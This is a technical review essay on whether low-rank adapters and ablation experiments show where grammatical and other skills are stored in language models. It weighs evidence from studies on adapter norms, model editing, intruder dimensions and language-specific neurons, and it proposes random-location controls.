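Text regularization could give the early layer the larger norm even if a unit of norm in the late layer has twice the effect on the test. Suppose a unit of norm in the late layer also adds a vector twice as long as one in the early layer does when the model reads ordinary text. The squared penalty per unit is then four times as high in the late layer, so the norm peaks in the early layer.

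SCALPEL's L2 penalty applies to A and B separately, not to their product, so its effect depends on how training changes the two factors. With rank 1, if A has length a and B has length b, the norm of BA is ab. For a given norm, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal, where it equals 2ab. Once training has balanced the two factors, the penalty is therefore proportional to the norm, which favours putting the whole change in the late layer. While A stays near its starting values and only B grows, the penalty behaves more like one on the squared norm. SCALPEL's short training runs probably keep it closer to this second case.

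The optimizer, AdamW, may matter more than either penalty. It divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Over such short runs, this would push the layers towards equal norms. The remaining differences would depend largely on how steady each layer's gradients were.

Layer sensitivities that are the same for every task cannot explain why morphology and syntax peak in different layers. If that difference holds up in repeated runs, it must come from a difference between the two groups of sentence pairs, which could be the form of the test. In an agreement pair, one word changes its form, while some syntactic pairs rearrange the words, and the layers where the score is easiest to change may differ between these formats. Researchers could check this by training an adapter on an arbitrary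 one-word contrast, such as making "chair" more probable than "table" in otherwise identical sentences. If its profile also peaked early, the early peak for morphology would probably come from the one-word format.

### Which adapters resemble each other

The similarity analysis has a more basic problem. Fu and colleagues write that they flatten "all learned LoRA weights", which could mean the numbers in A and B or those in the product BA. Only the product affects the model, and many pairs of A and B give the same product. For example, reversing the sign of every number in both A and B leaves BA unchanged because the two minus signs cancel.

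In the smallest possible case, A has one row of two numbers and B one column of two numbers. These three adapters all have the same product, a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), so they change the model in exactly the same way:

| A | B | Correlation of the flattened factors with those of the first adapter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 1.00 |
| (−1, −2) | (−3, −1) | −1.00 |
| (10, 20) | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.08 |

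Two adapters with the same product BA can look opposite or unrelated when their flattened factors are compared. At rank 2, swapping the two rows of A and the two columns of B changes the flattened list but not the product. Many other mixtures of the two directions have the same effect.

A shared random start has the opposite effect. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Suppose all the adapters start from the same A, whose numbers are typically about 0.01 in size, and training moves every number in A and B by 0.0016, about the most that SCALPEL's settings allow. For a square matrix, the flattened factors of two adapters would then have a correlation of about 0.95, even if training had moved them in unrelated ways. The correlation between their products would be close to zero. This is only a calculation from assumed starting values, but it shows how much they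 matter after such a short training run.

Starting every adapter from the same values raises all the correlations by about the same amount, so it wouldn't create clusters by itself. Clusters would appear if adapters shared starting values only within their own category, for example because the researchers trained each category in a separate session with its own random seed. Nothing suggests that Fu and colleagues did this, but the preprint doesn't give the seeds or starting values, so readers can't rule it out.

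The same assumptions give a reason to doubt that an adapter is the subspace of a skill. If the numbers in A start at around 0.01 and move by at most 0.0016, each row of A turns by no more than about nine degrees. The adapter would then respond to nearly the same two random directions of the input as before training, and training would mostly have determined what the adapter adds to the model, through B.

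Comparing the products avoids the ambiguity of the factors. A suitable measure for two adapters is the cosine similarity

similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries in B₁A₁ and B₂A₂) / (‖B₁A₁‖ × ‖B₂A₂‖)

Signs and scales that cancel within an adapter don't affect this number. It takes little computation, because the sum in the numerator can be found by multiplying the matching entries of two small matrices, B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ (each 2 by 2 at rank 2), and adding the products.

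Researchers would also need several adapters for each task, trained from different random starts. If two adapters for the same task are no more alike than adapters for unrelated tasks, the similarity chart can't be showing relations between skills. Even the products may differ between starts, since each adapter may read different random directions. In that case, it would be fairer to run all the adapters on the same sentences and compare the vectors they add to the residual stream.

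The claim about clusters also needs a statistical test. The 67 grammar sets form 2,211 pairs, and a two-dimensional chart must distort many of the distances between sets. Fu and colleagues report no measure of how well the sets cluster. They could compare the average similarity within categories with the average between categories, then shuffle the category labels thousands of times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

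Even a statistically solid cluster could reflect shared vocabulary rather than a shared grammatical rule. Two agreement sets may both contrast "has" with "have", so adapters trained on them might resemble each other only because both make the same words less probable. Training adapters on sets with the same rule but different words, or the same words but different rules, would separate these explanations.

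### Measuring the pieces by their effect

Switching off parts of an adapter is a more direct way to find out which ones matter. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with an adapter that adds a skill. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The adapter has 448 separate pieces, one for each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in each of the model's 64 layers. It achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from retraining the whole model on the same data. On MATH500, a set of math problems, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% after full retraining.

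Ward and colleagues set each piece of the adapter to zero in turn and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from those with the complete adapter. Pieces in the middle to late layers had the largest effects, especially those in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. Pieces in the MLP blocks mattered more than pieces in the attention blocks. Switching off all the attention pieces lowered performance, but the model still did better than the original. Switching off all the MLP pieces lowered it severely, and the model did worse than the original on one of the three benchmarks.

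The experiment didn't compare these effects with the norms of the pieces, so it doesn't show how inaccurate a SCALPEL-style profile would have been. Switching off one piece at a time can also miss pieces that substitute for each other. A change in the model's output probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that its reasoning changed, since the adapter also changes how the model writes.

The same procedure would be easy to apply to SCALPEL because its adapters for Llama-3.2-1B have only 112 pieces. Researchers could switch off each piece and measure how much of the preference for grammatical sentences returns and how much perplexity changes. In the two-layer example, the late layer's norm was twice the early layer's (4 versus 2), but its effect was four times as large (8 versus 2), so comparing norms would understate how much more the late layer contributed. Training adapters only in chosen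 layers would show whether changing other layers could have the same effect.

Another advantage of rank-1 pieces is that each one reduces its input to a single number per token. Ward and colleagues collected the texts on which these numbers were largest and used a language model to interpret them. The model classified 22% of the pieces as responding to one clear thing, such as the word "Wait". For a grammar adapter, this method could show whether a piece responds to verbs with singular subjects or to the word "has" wherever it occurs.

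A norm can also mislead within a single matrix. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, split each trained update into independent directions using singular value decomposition:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u, with strength σ. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared strengths, so a direction of a given strength adds the same amount whether it helps the task, harms it or does nothing. Tian and colleagues estimated each direction's effect on the task from the gradient of the loss on 128 examples. They report that a few directions accounted for most of the effect and that many others were neutral or harmful.

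Their main evidence is that changing only the strengths could improve a finished adapter. They tested rank-16 adapters for four tasks on two models. Three methods adjusted the strengths by estimated effect, and a fourth chose the directions at random. The best method beat the original adapter in seven of the eight cases. This overstates the value of the estimates, because random adjustment did best in one of the seven, and picking the best of four methods after seeing the test results makes some improvement likely by chance. Some gains were also tiny, such as 81.5% to 81.6% on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. The largest gain, from 74.0% to 78.4% on common-sense questions with Llama-3.1-8B, is more convincing, since random adjustment reached only 74.3%.

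The failures are just as relevant to layer profiles because they show that two updates of similar size, built from the same directions, can have very different effects. Tian and colleagues adjusted the strengths in each matrix while keeping their sum fixed and the directions unchanged. One such adjustment lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a strict instruction-following test from 59.0% to 17.3%.

They also found that, in an adapter they trained on Qwen3-8B to follow instructions, the matrices that write to the residual stream pushed it in similar directions in many layers. Since the stream carries each addition forward, several layers may be able to make much of the same change. Nobody has tested whether SCALPEL's adapters also push in similar directions across layers. If they do, a layer profile largely describes how training divided one change among the layers, and another division might have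 lowered the model's accuracy just as much.

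## Does removing a skill at one place show that the skill was stored there?

If repeated training runs gave the same layer profile, and switching off pieces of the adapter confirmed which ones removed the skill, researchers would know where the adapter acts. They could still be wrong about where the skill is stored, because an edit can block a skill at a place that had no part in producing it.

### The case for inferring a location from an edit

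The best argument for the inference is that the adapter is tightly constrained. A SCALPEL adapter has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, it can change each matrix in only two directions, and its training penalizes large weights and any effect on ordinary text. If such a limited change removes one skill and little else, it seems to act on something specific to that skill. A random change of the same size would almost certainly not have this effect.

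A broader version of this view treats every adapter design as a hypothesis about the model's structure. For LoRA, the hypothesis is that a few directions per matrix are enough. For PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts training from the strongest directions already in each weight matrix, the hypothesis is that those directions matter. If one design outperforms another with the same number of trained parameters, that is weak evidence for its hypothesis, because a design can also do better by being easier to optimize.

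How much a successful edit tells us depends on how often the same edit would succeed in the wrong place:

odds after = odds before × P(success | right place) / P(success | wrong place)

Suppose one of 16 layers holds a skill, so the odds that any given layer holds it are 1 to 15. If an edit removes the skill 90% of the time in the right layer and 1% of the time in a wrong one, a success raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the edit works 60% of the time in a wrong layer, the probability after a success is only 9%. The relevant comparison for telling these cases apart is an adapter trained just as hard in a randomly chosen place. The failure of random changes doesn't show which case applies, because those changes weren't trained to remove the skill.

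### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

They first replicated an earlier method called inference-time intervention. For each head, they trained a probe to tell truthful answers from false ones using the head's output, then chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answers, they added a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head. This vector pointed from the average activation for false answers towards the average for truthful ones. Separate judge models then scored how truthful and how informative the answers were. The informativeness score is needed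 because a model could avoid saying anything false by refusing to answer.

Location seemed to matter a great deal with these fixed vectors. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads did much better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have accepted this as a successful control.

But the comparison favoured the probed heads, because the same activations determined both which heads to choose and which vectors to add. At a head where the probe did badly, the vector was probably mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the fixed vectors with the best edit they could train at each location. They used a rank-1 adapter on the matrices that carry the heads' outputs into the residual stream:

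new stream = old stream + (a · o) W b

Here o is the joined output of all the heads in a layer, and W is the layer's output matrix. The trained vector b determines what the edit adds, and the trained vector a determines how strongly it acts on each input. Setting the entries of b to zero for all other heads confines the edit to the chosen heads.

The training objective was a preference loss called IPO. Like SCALPEL's loss, it uses the gap between the log-probabilities of paired right and wrong answers, but SCALPEL's signed gap has no target, while IPO stops changing the gap once it has moved by a set amount. The settings correspond to targets of between 1 and 5 nats.

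A rank-1 adapter on all the heads gave the best result in the experiment, and the trained edit at the 16 probed heads worked about as well. But trained edits at random heads were often just as good, even though those same heads had looked useless with the fixed vectors. Wang and Veitch concluded that the success at the probed heads was no evidence that truthfulness was located there.

An edit to sixteen heads might be flexible enough to produce any behaviour. To rule this out, the researchers picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit at each one. Five of these edits worked as well as the adapter on all heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, and even allowing for the small sample, the number is unlikely to be below 70. Someone who tried only one of these heads would seem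 to have located the skill very precisely.

The other 19 heads did not match the full adapter, so location made some difference to how well the edit worked. As the method is described, only b is restricted to the chosen head, while a can read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one head could use information from another. This makes the experiment a weaker test of what a single head contains. It is still a fair test of the inference from SCALPEL, because SCALPEL's adapters can also read everything that reaches the matrix they modify.

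In one result more favourable to SCALPEL, the probed heads did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice scores, which compare the model's probabilities for given answers. SCALPEL's forced-choice accuracy is this kind of measure, so location may matter more for it than for the text a model writes. But the difference between probed and random heads was smaller with trained edits than with fixed vectors, and Wang and Veitch warn that it isn't rigorous evidence of localization even for multiple-choice scores.

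Their experiment also strengthened a behaviour instead of removing one, and truthfulness is a much vaguer target than subject-verb agreement. Grammar adapters might therefore not work equally well at random locations, but given this result, we can't assume they would fail there.

### Overwriting a fact in the wrong layer

Doubts about this inference go back to research on editing facts. The editing method ROME changes what a model outputs about a subject with a rank-one update to a single MLP matrix. Its developers chose the layer partly by causal tracing, which, for each fact, adds noise to the subject's name, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

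Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to overwrite it at several layers, from the first to the last. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

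The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results for the individual facts raised this only to 94.8%. The edits had succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so little variation remained for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making its right answer less probable. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

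They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information built up in other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where the model carries a fact, but that is different from showing where an edit can change the answer. The same distinction limits what SCALPEL shows about where a skill is stored, because a successful edit only shows where the model's answer can be changed.

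### Why a rank-one change can be enough

An adapter with very few directions can remove a skill that uses many, because a forced choice depends on a single difference between two scores. Suppose a toy model chooses its next word from three numerical clues about the subject: the form of the noun, the word "this" or "these", and whether "and" joins two nouns. Each clue is 1 if it points to a plural subject, −1 if it points to a singular one and 0 if it is absent. A weight matrix W turns the clues into scores for three words:

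| Score for | Noun clue | "This/these" clue | "And" clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "is" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "often" | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For "These keys", the clues are (1, 1, 0). The score for "are" is 2 + 1 = 3 and the score for "is" is −1 − 1 = −2, so "are" leads by 5. For "This key", the clues are (−1, −1, 0) and "is" leads by 5. The matrix has rank 3, so the calculation uses all three directions of the input.

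The gap between "are" and "is" is the first row minus the second, (3, 2, 1), multiplied by the clues. A rank-1 adapter can read exactly this combination with A = (3, 2, 1) and then lower one score and raise the other by half of it, with B = (−½, ½, 0). Its product is

BA = rows (−1.5, −1, −0.5), (1.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0)

Adding this to W gives:

| Score for | Noun clue | "This/these" clue | "And" clue |
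|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "often" | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The scores for "are" and "is" are now equal for every subject, and the score for "often" hasn't changed. Doubling the adapter's strength, with B = (−1, 1, 0), swaps the first two rows of the original table, so the model always gives the wrong verb a higher score. With 300 clues instead of three, A would contain 300 numbers, but the adapter would still have rank 1. We therefore can't use the rank needed to block this choice to estimate how many directions the model uses to make it.

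The example also explains the lack of side effects. The adapter is selective because it acts on the difference between two particular words and leaves the clues untouched. We should expect any edit that cancels a result just before the model uses it to remove the skill well and do little other damage.

Adapters at many different layers can remove the same skill. Suppose layer 8 computes whether the subject is singular or plural and writes the result to the residual stream. An adapter in layer 9, 12 or 15 could read that result and add its negative to cancel it. An adapter in layer 3 could instead corrupt the inputs that layer 8 needs. Some layers have better access to the information than others, but the training objective doesn't favour the layer that originally computed it.

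A low-rank edit can provide some information about the model. If a rank-1 change to a single matrix removed agreement across many verbs and sentence types, that matrix would have to receive some usable signal about the subject's number, and the change would have to affect all those verb choices. But SCALPEL's full adapter acts on 112 matrices in two directions each, or 224 directions in total, and even the version limited to ten components has 20 if each component is one matrix. Fu and colleagues interpret success at low rank as evidence that skills occupy low-dimensional subspaces, although it could equally well show that two-option tests are easy to disrupt.

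### Structure that the adapter brings with it

The inference also assumes that training finds directions the model already uses. This holds in the toy example, because A matches the combination of clues that decides between "are" and "is", but a real adapter can introduce directions the model wasn't using.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two training methods by applying singular value decomposition to the complete weight matrices before and after training. They looked for "intruder dimensions", directions in the new matrix that don't closely resemble any direction in the original. They examined the ten strongest directions of each matrix in RoBERTa and several versions of Llama.

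LoRA training regularly produced intruders, while training all the weights almost never did, even when both methods learned the task equally well. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent from a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048, which gives LoRA much more freedom. The low rank therefore seems to be part of the reason an adapter's changes differ from the model's structure, even though it is supposed to make the adapter reveal that structure.

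Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the intruders in finished models. The models became much better again at predicting text like their original training data and lost little performance on the new task. Much of what the adapters had added was evidently unnecessary for the task and harmful elsewhere.

SCALPEL's changes are probably too small to produce intruders of this strength. If the entries of A start at about 0.01 and the entries of B reach 0.0016, each direction in the scaled update has a strength of about 0.26. The strongest directions in a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of random numbers with a typical size of 0.02 have a strength of about 1.8, and trained matrices usually have some that are stronger. The update probably still adds new directions, although weak ones, because the directions that A reads are likely to be close to random after such a short training run.

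*From Behavior to Geometry* (Wang, He and Ling, 2026) examines whether LoRA reshapes distinctions that a model already makes internally or creates new ones. The test task was word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. LoRA created new distinctions, concentrated in the middle layers and at the words that mattered most for the task. The researchers link this to the adapters' weakness on text from other domains. A map of these adapters would therefore peak clearly in the middle layers, but the peak would show where training had added something.

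*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* suggests the opposite. It reports that LoRA favours features already common in the model's original training data, whereas full fine-tuning favours simple ones. This would make adapters more likely to build on what the model already has. The findings may be compatible, because the search for intruders compared only the directions in which a matrix writes its output. An adapter could respond to familiar features of the input and write the result in an unfamiliar direction. Even so, a feature that is common in the training data need not be the one the model uses for agreement.

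All three sources studied adapters that teach a model something. Whether adapters trained to remove a skill behave the same way is an open question. Running the same analysis on SCALPEL's adapters could help answer it.

### Location does affect what an adapter learns

Looking for the right location is useful only if some locations work better than others. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, present the best evidence that locations differ. They used adapters to teach Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of invented material: new words ("daxel" means bird), new facts (the capital of Norvessa is Lumo), rules about when to ask the user for missing information, causes and effects, and multi-step procedures. Some adapters covered all 32 layers, and others covered only eight layers in the early, middle or late part of the model.

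They measured acquisition, which is accuracy on direct and reworded questions, and transfer, which is accuracy on less familiar uses of the same material. A third measure, boundedness, is how often the model correctly refrains from applying what it has learned. Because an adapter on 32 layers has more capacity than one on eight, they also ran a version in which the smaller adapters had four times the rank. These are some of its results, in percent:

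| Material and measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words: acquisition | 94.4 | 86.3 | 76.1 | 100.0 |
| New facts: acquisition | 35.3 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| New facts: transfer | 18.9 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 82.9 |
| Rules for asking: boundedness | 83.1 | 88.7 | 64.9 | 91.1 |
| Procedures: transfer | 44.4 | 60.9 | 50.9 | 64.4 |

The early layers were best for learning new words and worst for learning new facts, so no single region was easiest to train for both. Late layers did better than early layers at transferring facts in all five model families that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, by 8 to 63 points. Early layers did better for new words in four of the five families, but in Qwen the late layers did better by 48 points.

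Some of the finer differences are unreliable. Each figure is an average of only three training runs. One of the other controls seems to have repeated the main experiment's settings for the early-layer adapters, but transfer of new words was 64.2% in that control and 40.6% in the main experiment. In the comparison across models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in the overall pattern (34.2%) than the kind of material did (25.0%).

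Even so, the main contrasts are large, and they show that location can matter for a trained adapter. They are also compatible with Wang and Veitch's results. Alpaca may already have had most of the knowledge it needed to answer truthfully, so an edit only had to change which answer it gave, and many heads could do that. Learning that Lumo is the capital of Norvessa requires linking two names that never appeared together in the model's earlier training, and some layers may be much better suited to making that link.

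But these results don't show that the skill was stored in the layer where the adapter works best. Norvessa doesn't exist, so the model stored nothing about its capital before training, yet the adapters still worked much better in late layers than in early ones. Adapters can therefore work much better in certain layers, and do so repeatably, even when there is no stored skill. The difference reflects what information reaches a layer and how easily a change there affects the answer.

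The best layers for facts also seem to depend on the editing method. Hase and colleagues found that early to middle MLP layers were best for overwriting a fact, while LoRA learned new facts best in late layers. The comparison isn't clean because the models and tasks also differ, but a fixed storage place for facts would not by itself predict the difference. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their results as a map of where interventions work and reject the conclusion that each kind of learning has its own module.

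### A random-location control for grammar

The main experiments in the SCALPEL preprint include no random-location control. To run one for subject-verb agreement, researchers would choose a small set of matrices, for example the ten with the largest updates in an adapter trained on half of the sentences. They would then train new adapters on the other half of the sentences, some in the selected matrices and others in randomly chosen sets of ten matrices.

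The random sets should contain the same types of matrices as the chosen set, since an MLP matrix in Llama is larger than an attention matrix. Each set also needs its own learning rate search, because a control could fail simply because its rate was poorly chosen. Wang and Veitch used a rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads together.

The result that matters is how many random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, at the same rise in perplexity. If k out of N random sets do so, then

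p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 99 random sets, p is 0.01 if none of them matches the chosen set and 0.21 if 20 do. A comparison with the average random set would be too easy to pass. In Alpaca, a head that matched the full adapter would have beaten the average head, but 5 of the 24 random heads did as well, so p is 0.24.

Beating the random sets would still not be enough, because some layers may be easier to edit whatever the skill. In the experiments on facts, the choice of layer predicted success far better than anything about the individual fact. The control therefore needs a comparison skill, such as the arbitrary preference for "chair" over "table", trained in the same places. These invented results show how the two controls work together:

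| Interpretation | Drop in agreement: chosen set | Random sets | Drop in comparison skill: chosen set | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location makes no difference | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| The chosen set is easy to edit | 40 points | 10 points | 40 points | 10 points |
| The chosen set is special for agreement | 40 points | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

Only the last row would support a claim specifically about agreement. The drop should also appear on other BLiMP agreement sets and on ordinary sentences.

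A further experiment would leave the chosen matrices unchanged and train adapters everywhere else. If these adapters removed agreement just as cleanly, the chosen matrices would be a convenient place to block the skill but not the only one. If the adapters failed, even with many more matrices to change, the case for the chosen location would be much stronger. That failure still wouldn't show that the chosen matrices compute agreement. A few attention heads that only carry the subject's number to the verb could produce the same result, because the model couldn't reliably choose the right verb form without them.

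## Do other ablation methods find language skills modular or distributed?

Unlike training an adapter, switching off part of a model can't add anything new to it. If a model handles Chinese worse without certain neurons, either those neurons contributed to its Chinese or later layers depended on their usual values. Researchers have tried this on skills ranging from whole languages to single grammatical contrasts, and found the clearest signs of modular encoding for whole languages and the weakest for single contrasts.

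### Switching off a language

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For every neuron in the feed-forward blocks of three models, they measured the average size of its activation on each kind. They then calculated the neuron's share for, say, Chinese:

share = average activation on Chinese / sum of the averages on all four kinds

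A neuron with averages of 6 on Chinese, 2 on Spanish, 1 on English and 1 on code has a Chinese share of 60%. A neuron with no preference has a 25% share for each.

For each kind of text, they switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest shares, after excluding the 0.1% that were most active overall. They measured how much the model's loss rose on each of the four kinds of text and subtracted the rise caused by switching off a random 2% of neurons. This gives a damage matrix with a row for each set of neurons removed and a column for each skill tested. If the skills are modular, the numbers on the diagonal are large and the others are close to zero.

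| Model | Average extra loss on the target text (nats) | Average extra loss on the other texts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A rise of 3.37 nats multiplies perplexity by 29. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats, multiplying perplexity by over 5,000. Removing the same neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. The negative averages mean that these neurons mattered slightly less for the other texts than random neurons did.

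The results were different when the researchers repeated the procedure on exam questions sorted into four subject groups, including biomedical and quantitative subjects. A probe identified a question's group from the activations with over 85% accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for any group. For languages and code, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed that threshold. Removing the top 2% of neurons for a group lowered accuracy by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on that group and 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

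The target subject was damaged more than the others, so Armstrong and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the matrices for subjects flat. They also report that target damage was never more than 2.4 times the damage elsewhere, but a model with average damage of 0.03 elsewhere and at least 0.12 on the target would have a ratio of about 4. Even so, the contrast with languages is large.

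The way they chose the neurons partly explains the clean separation between languages. A neuron with a high Chinese share is nearly inactive on English text, and switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing. Low damage to English therefore follows partly from the selection method, but high damage to Chinese does not, since a neuron can be active without being needed. Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier method that also chose neurons by their activity, and a later test in which removing those neurons had almost no language-specific effect.

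The small overlap between the sets for different languages is also weak evidence that language skills are modular. Each neuron's shares add up to 100%, so a neuron can't rank near the top for two languages at once. Two random sets, each with 2% of the neurons, would have about 1% of their combined neurons in common, and the language sets had at most 0.3%. Most of the sets for school subjects overlapped just as little, although the subjects were not modular.

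It is uncertain how concentrated the languages are because the paper gives two figures. According to its list of contributions, removing 2% of neurons causes about 94% of the maximum damage across all languages and models, but the average in its results section is 72%. The higher figure resembles the result for Chinese in Mistral, where removing 2% of neurons did 95% as much damage as removing 5%. The lower figure is the safer average, and it means that more than a quarter of the effect depends on other neurons. Most of the removed neurons were also not strict specialists. The four sets together contain 8% of a model's neurons, but at most 1.14% of the model's neurons passed the 60% threshold, so about six in seven of the removed neurons fell below it.

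A damage matrix can also reveal sharing only among the skills it tests. When the researchers added a test of math word problems, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons. In Llama, removing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13 points, and removing the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10. The test had only 150 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but removing the code neurons hurt math in all three models, even though those neurons had looked dedicated to code.

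Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only for kinds of training text that already use different tokens. Chinese and English share almost no tokens, while questions about biology and physics share many. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures of text. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last few layers, close to where the model chooses its next token, so removing the Chinese neurons may have damaged the model's ability to produce Chinese words more than any knowledge of Chinese grammar.

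### What zeroing adds to the damage

Most of these experiments switch off a part by setting its output to zero, which can do more than remove information. Suppose a neuron's output is always close to 10, rising to 10.5 after a plural subject and falling to 9.5 after a singular one. During training, the later layers adjusted to receiving about 10.

| New value after a plural subject | Change in the output | Effect |
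|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.5 | Removes the subject's number and the usual level of 10 |
| 10, the average | −0.5 | Removes only the subject's number |
| 9.5, taken from a sentence with a singular subject | −1 | Replaces "plural" with "singular" |

Zeroing the neuron changes its output 21 times as much as replacing it with its average of 10 does. If the model fails at agreement after zeroing, the cause may be the loss of that average rather than the loss of the information the neuron carried, and the model may fail at many other things too. But an average can also be a value the neuron never produces, such as 10 for a neuron that always outputs either 0 or 20. Using the neuron's output from a contrasting sentence avoids this, although that value may not fit with the rest of the activations.

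If the neurons chosen for ablation usually have large outputs, zeroing them disturbs the model more, regardless of their function. Zeroing the same number of random neurons as a control doesn't fully correct for this, because most random neurons have small outputs. The control neurons should match the chosen ones in output size as well as number.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, checked how much the replacement value mattered when they removed five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needed for math. Zeroing the heads' outputs lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on word problems and 60.2 points on simple arithmetic. Replacing the outputs with averages lowered it by 36.3 and 55.4 points. Abnormal activations therefore can't explain most of the damage here, but this may not hold for other parts or other models.

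Removing part of a model can also improve its performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal helped on a task, then tested the removals on new examples. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

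They offer a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. Two tasks share an input U. The right answer on the first task doesn't depend on U, while on the second it includes 2 × U. If one head supplies w × U on both tasks, and U is always 1 or −1, the total squared error from U is

w² + (2 − w)²

The total error is smallest at w = 1, where each task has an error of 1. Removing the head sets w to 0, which lowers the first error to 0 and raises the second to 4. Training produced the head as a compromise between the two tasks because it lowered their total error. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism caused the gains in real models. But the example shows that an average over several other tasks can hide the fact that they share a head with the removed skill, because a gain on one task may cancel a loss on another.

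### A region for language in general

Certain areas of the human brain respond strongly to sentences and much less to lists of invented words. In a 2024 study that Hanna and colleagues describe, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast to look for a language network in language models, selecting the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and non-words. These neurons predicted brain recordings better than random neurons did, and setting them to zero harmed the models' performance.

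Hanna and colleagues object that this selection method favours neurons with large activations. In some models, a few outlier neurons have values up to 20 times those of others in the same layer, so any difference between their responses to sentences and non-words is likely to be large too. Even rounding these values coarsely can ruin a model, so the damage may have come from zeroing outliers rather than from removing a language network. The objection doesn't establish that the selected neurons were outliers. Zeroing other neurons with similar activation sizes and comparing the damage could help distinguish the two explanations.

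Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to perform a task. Five of their tasks tested formal competence, meaning getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. Five others tested functional competence, such as recalling a country's capital or tracking which box holds an apple. For each task, they ranked the connections by their estimated effect and kept the fewest that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a contrasting prompt.

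They compared the circuits in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either circuit. They measured cross-task performance by running one task's circuit on another task. A score of 0 is the level with contrasting activations everywhere, and 1 is the level of the full model.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
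|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.15 means they share about 26% of their connections, and 0.11 means about 20%. Formal tasks therefore have only slightly more in common with each other than with functional tasks, which counts against a single region for grammar. By comparison, the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of only 0.43, although the two tasks need nearly the same knowledge.

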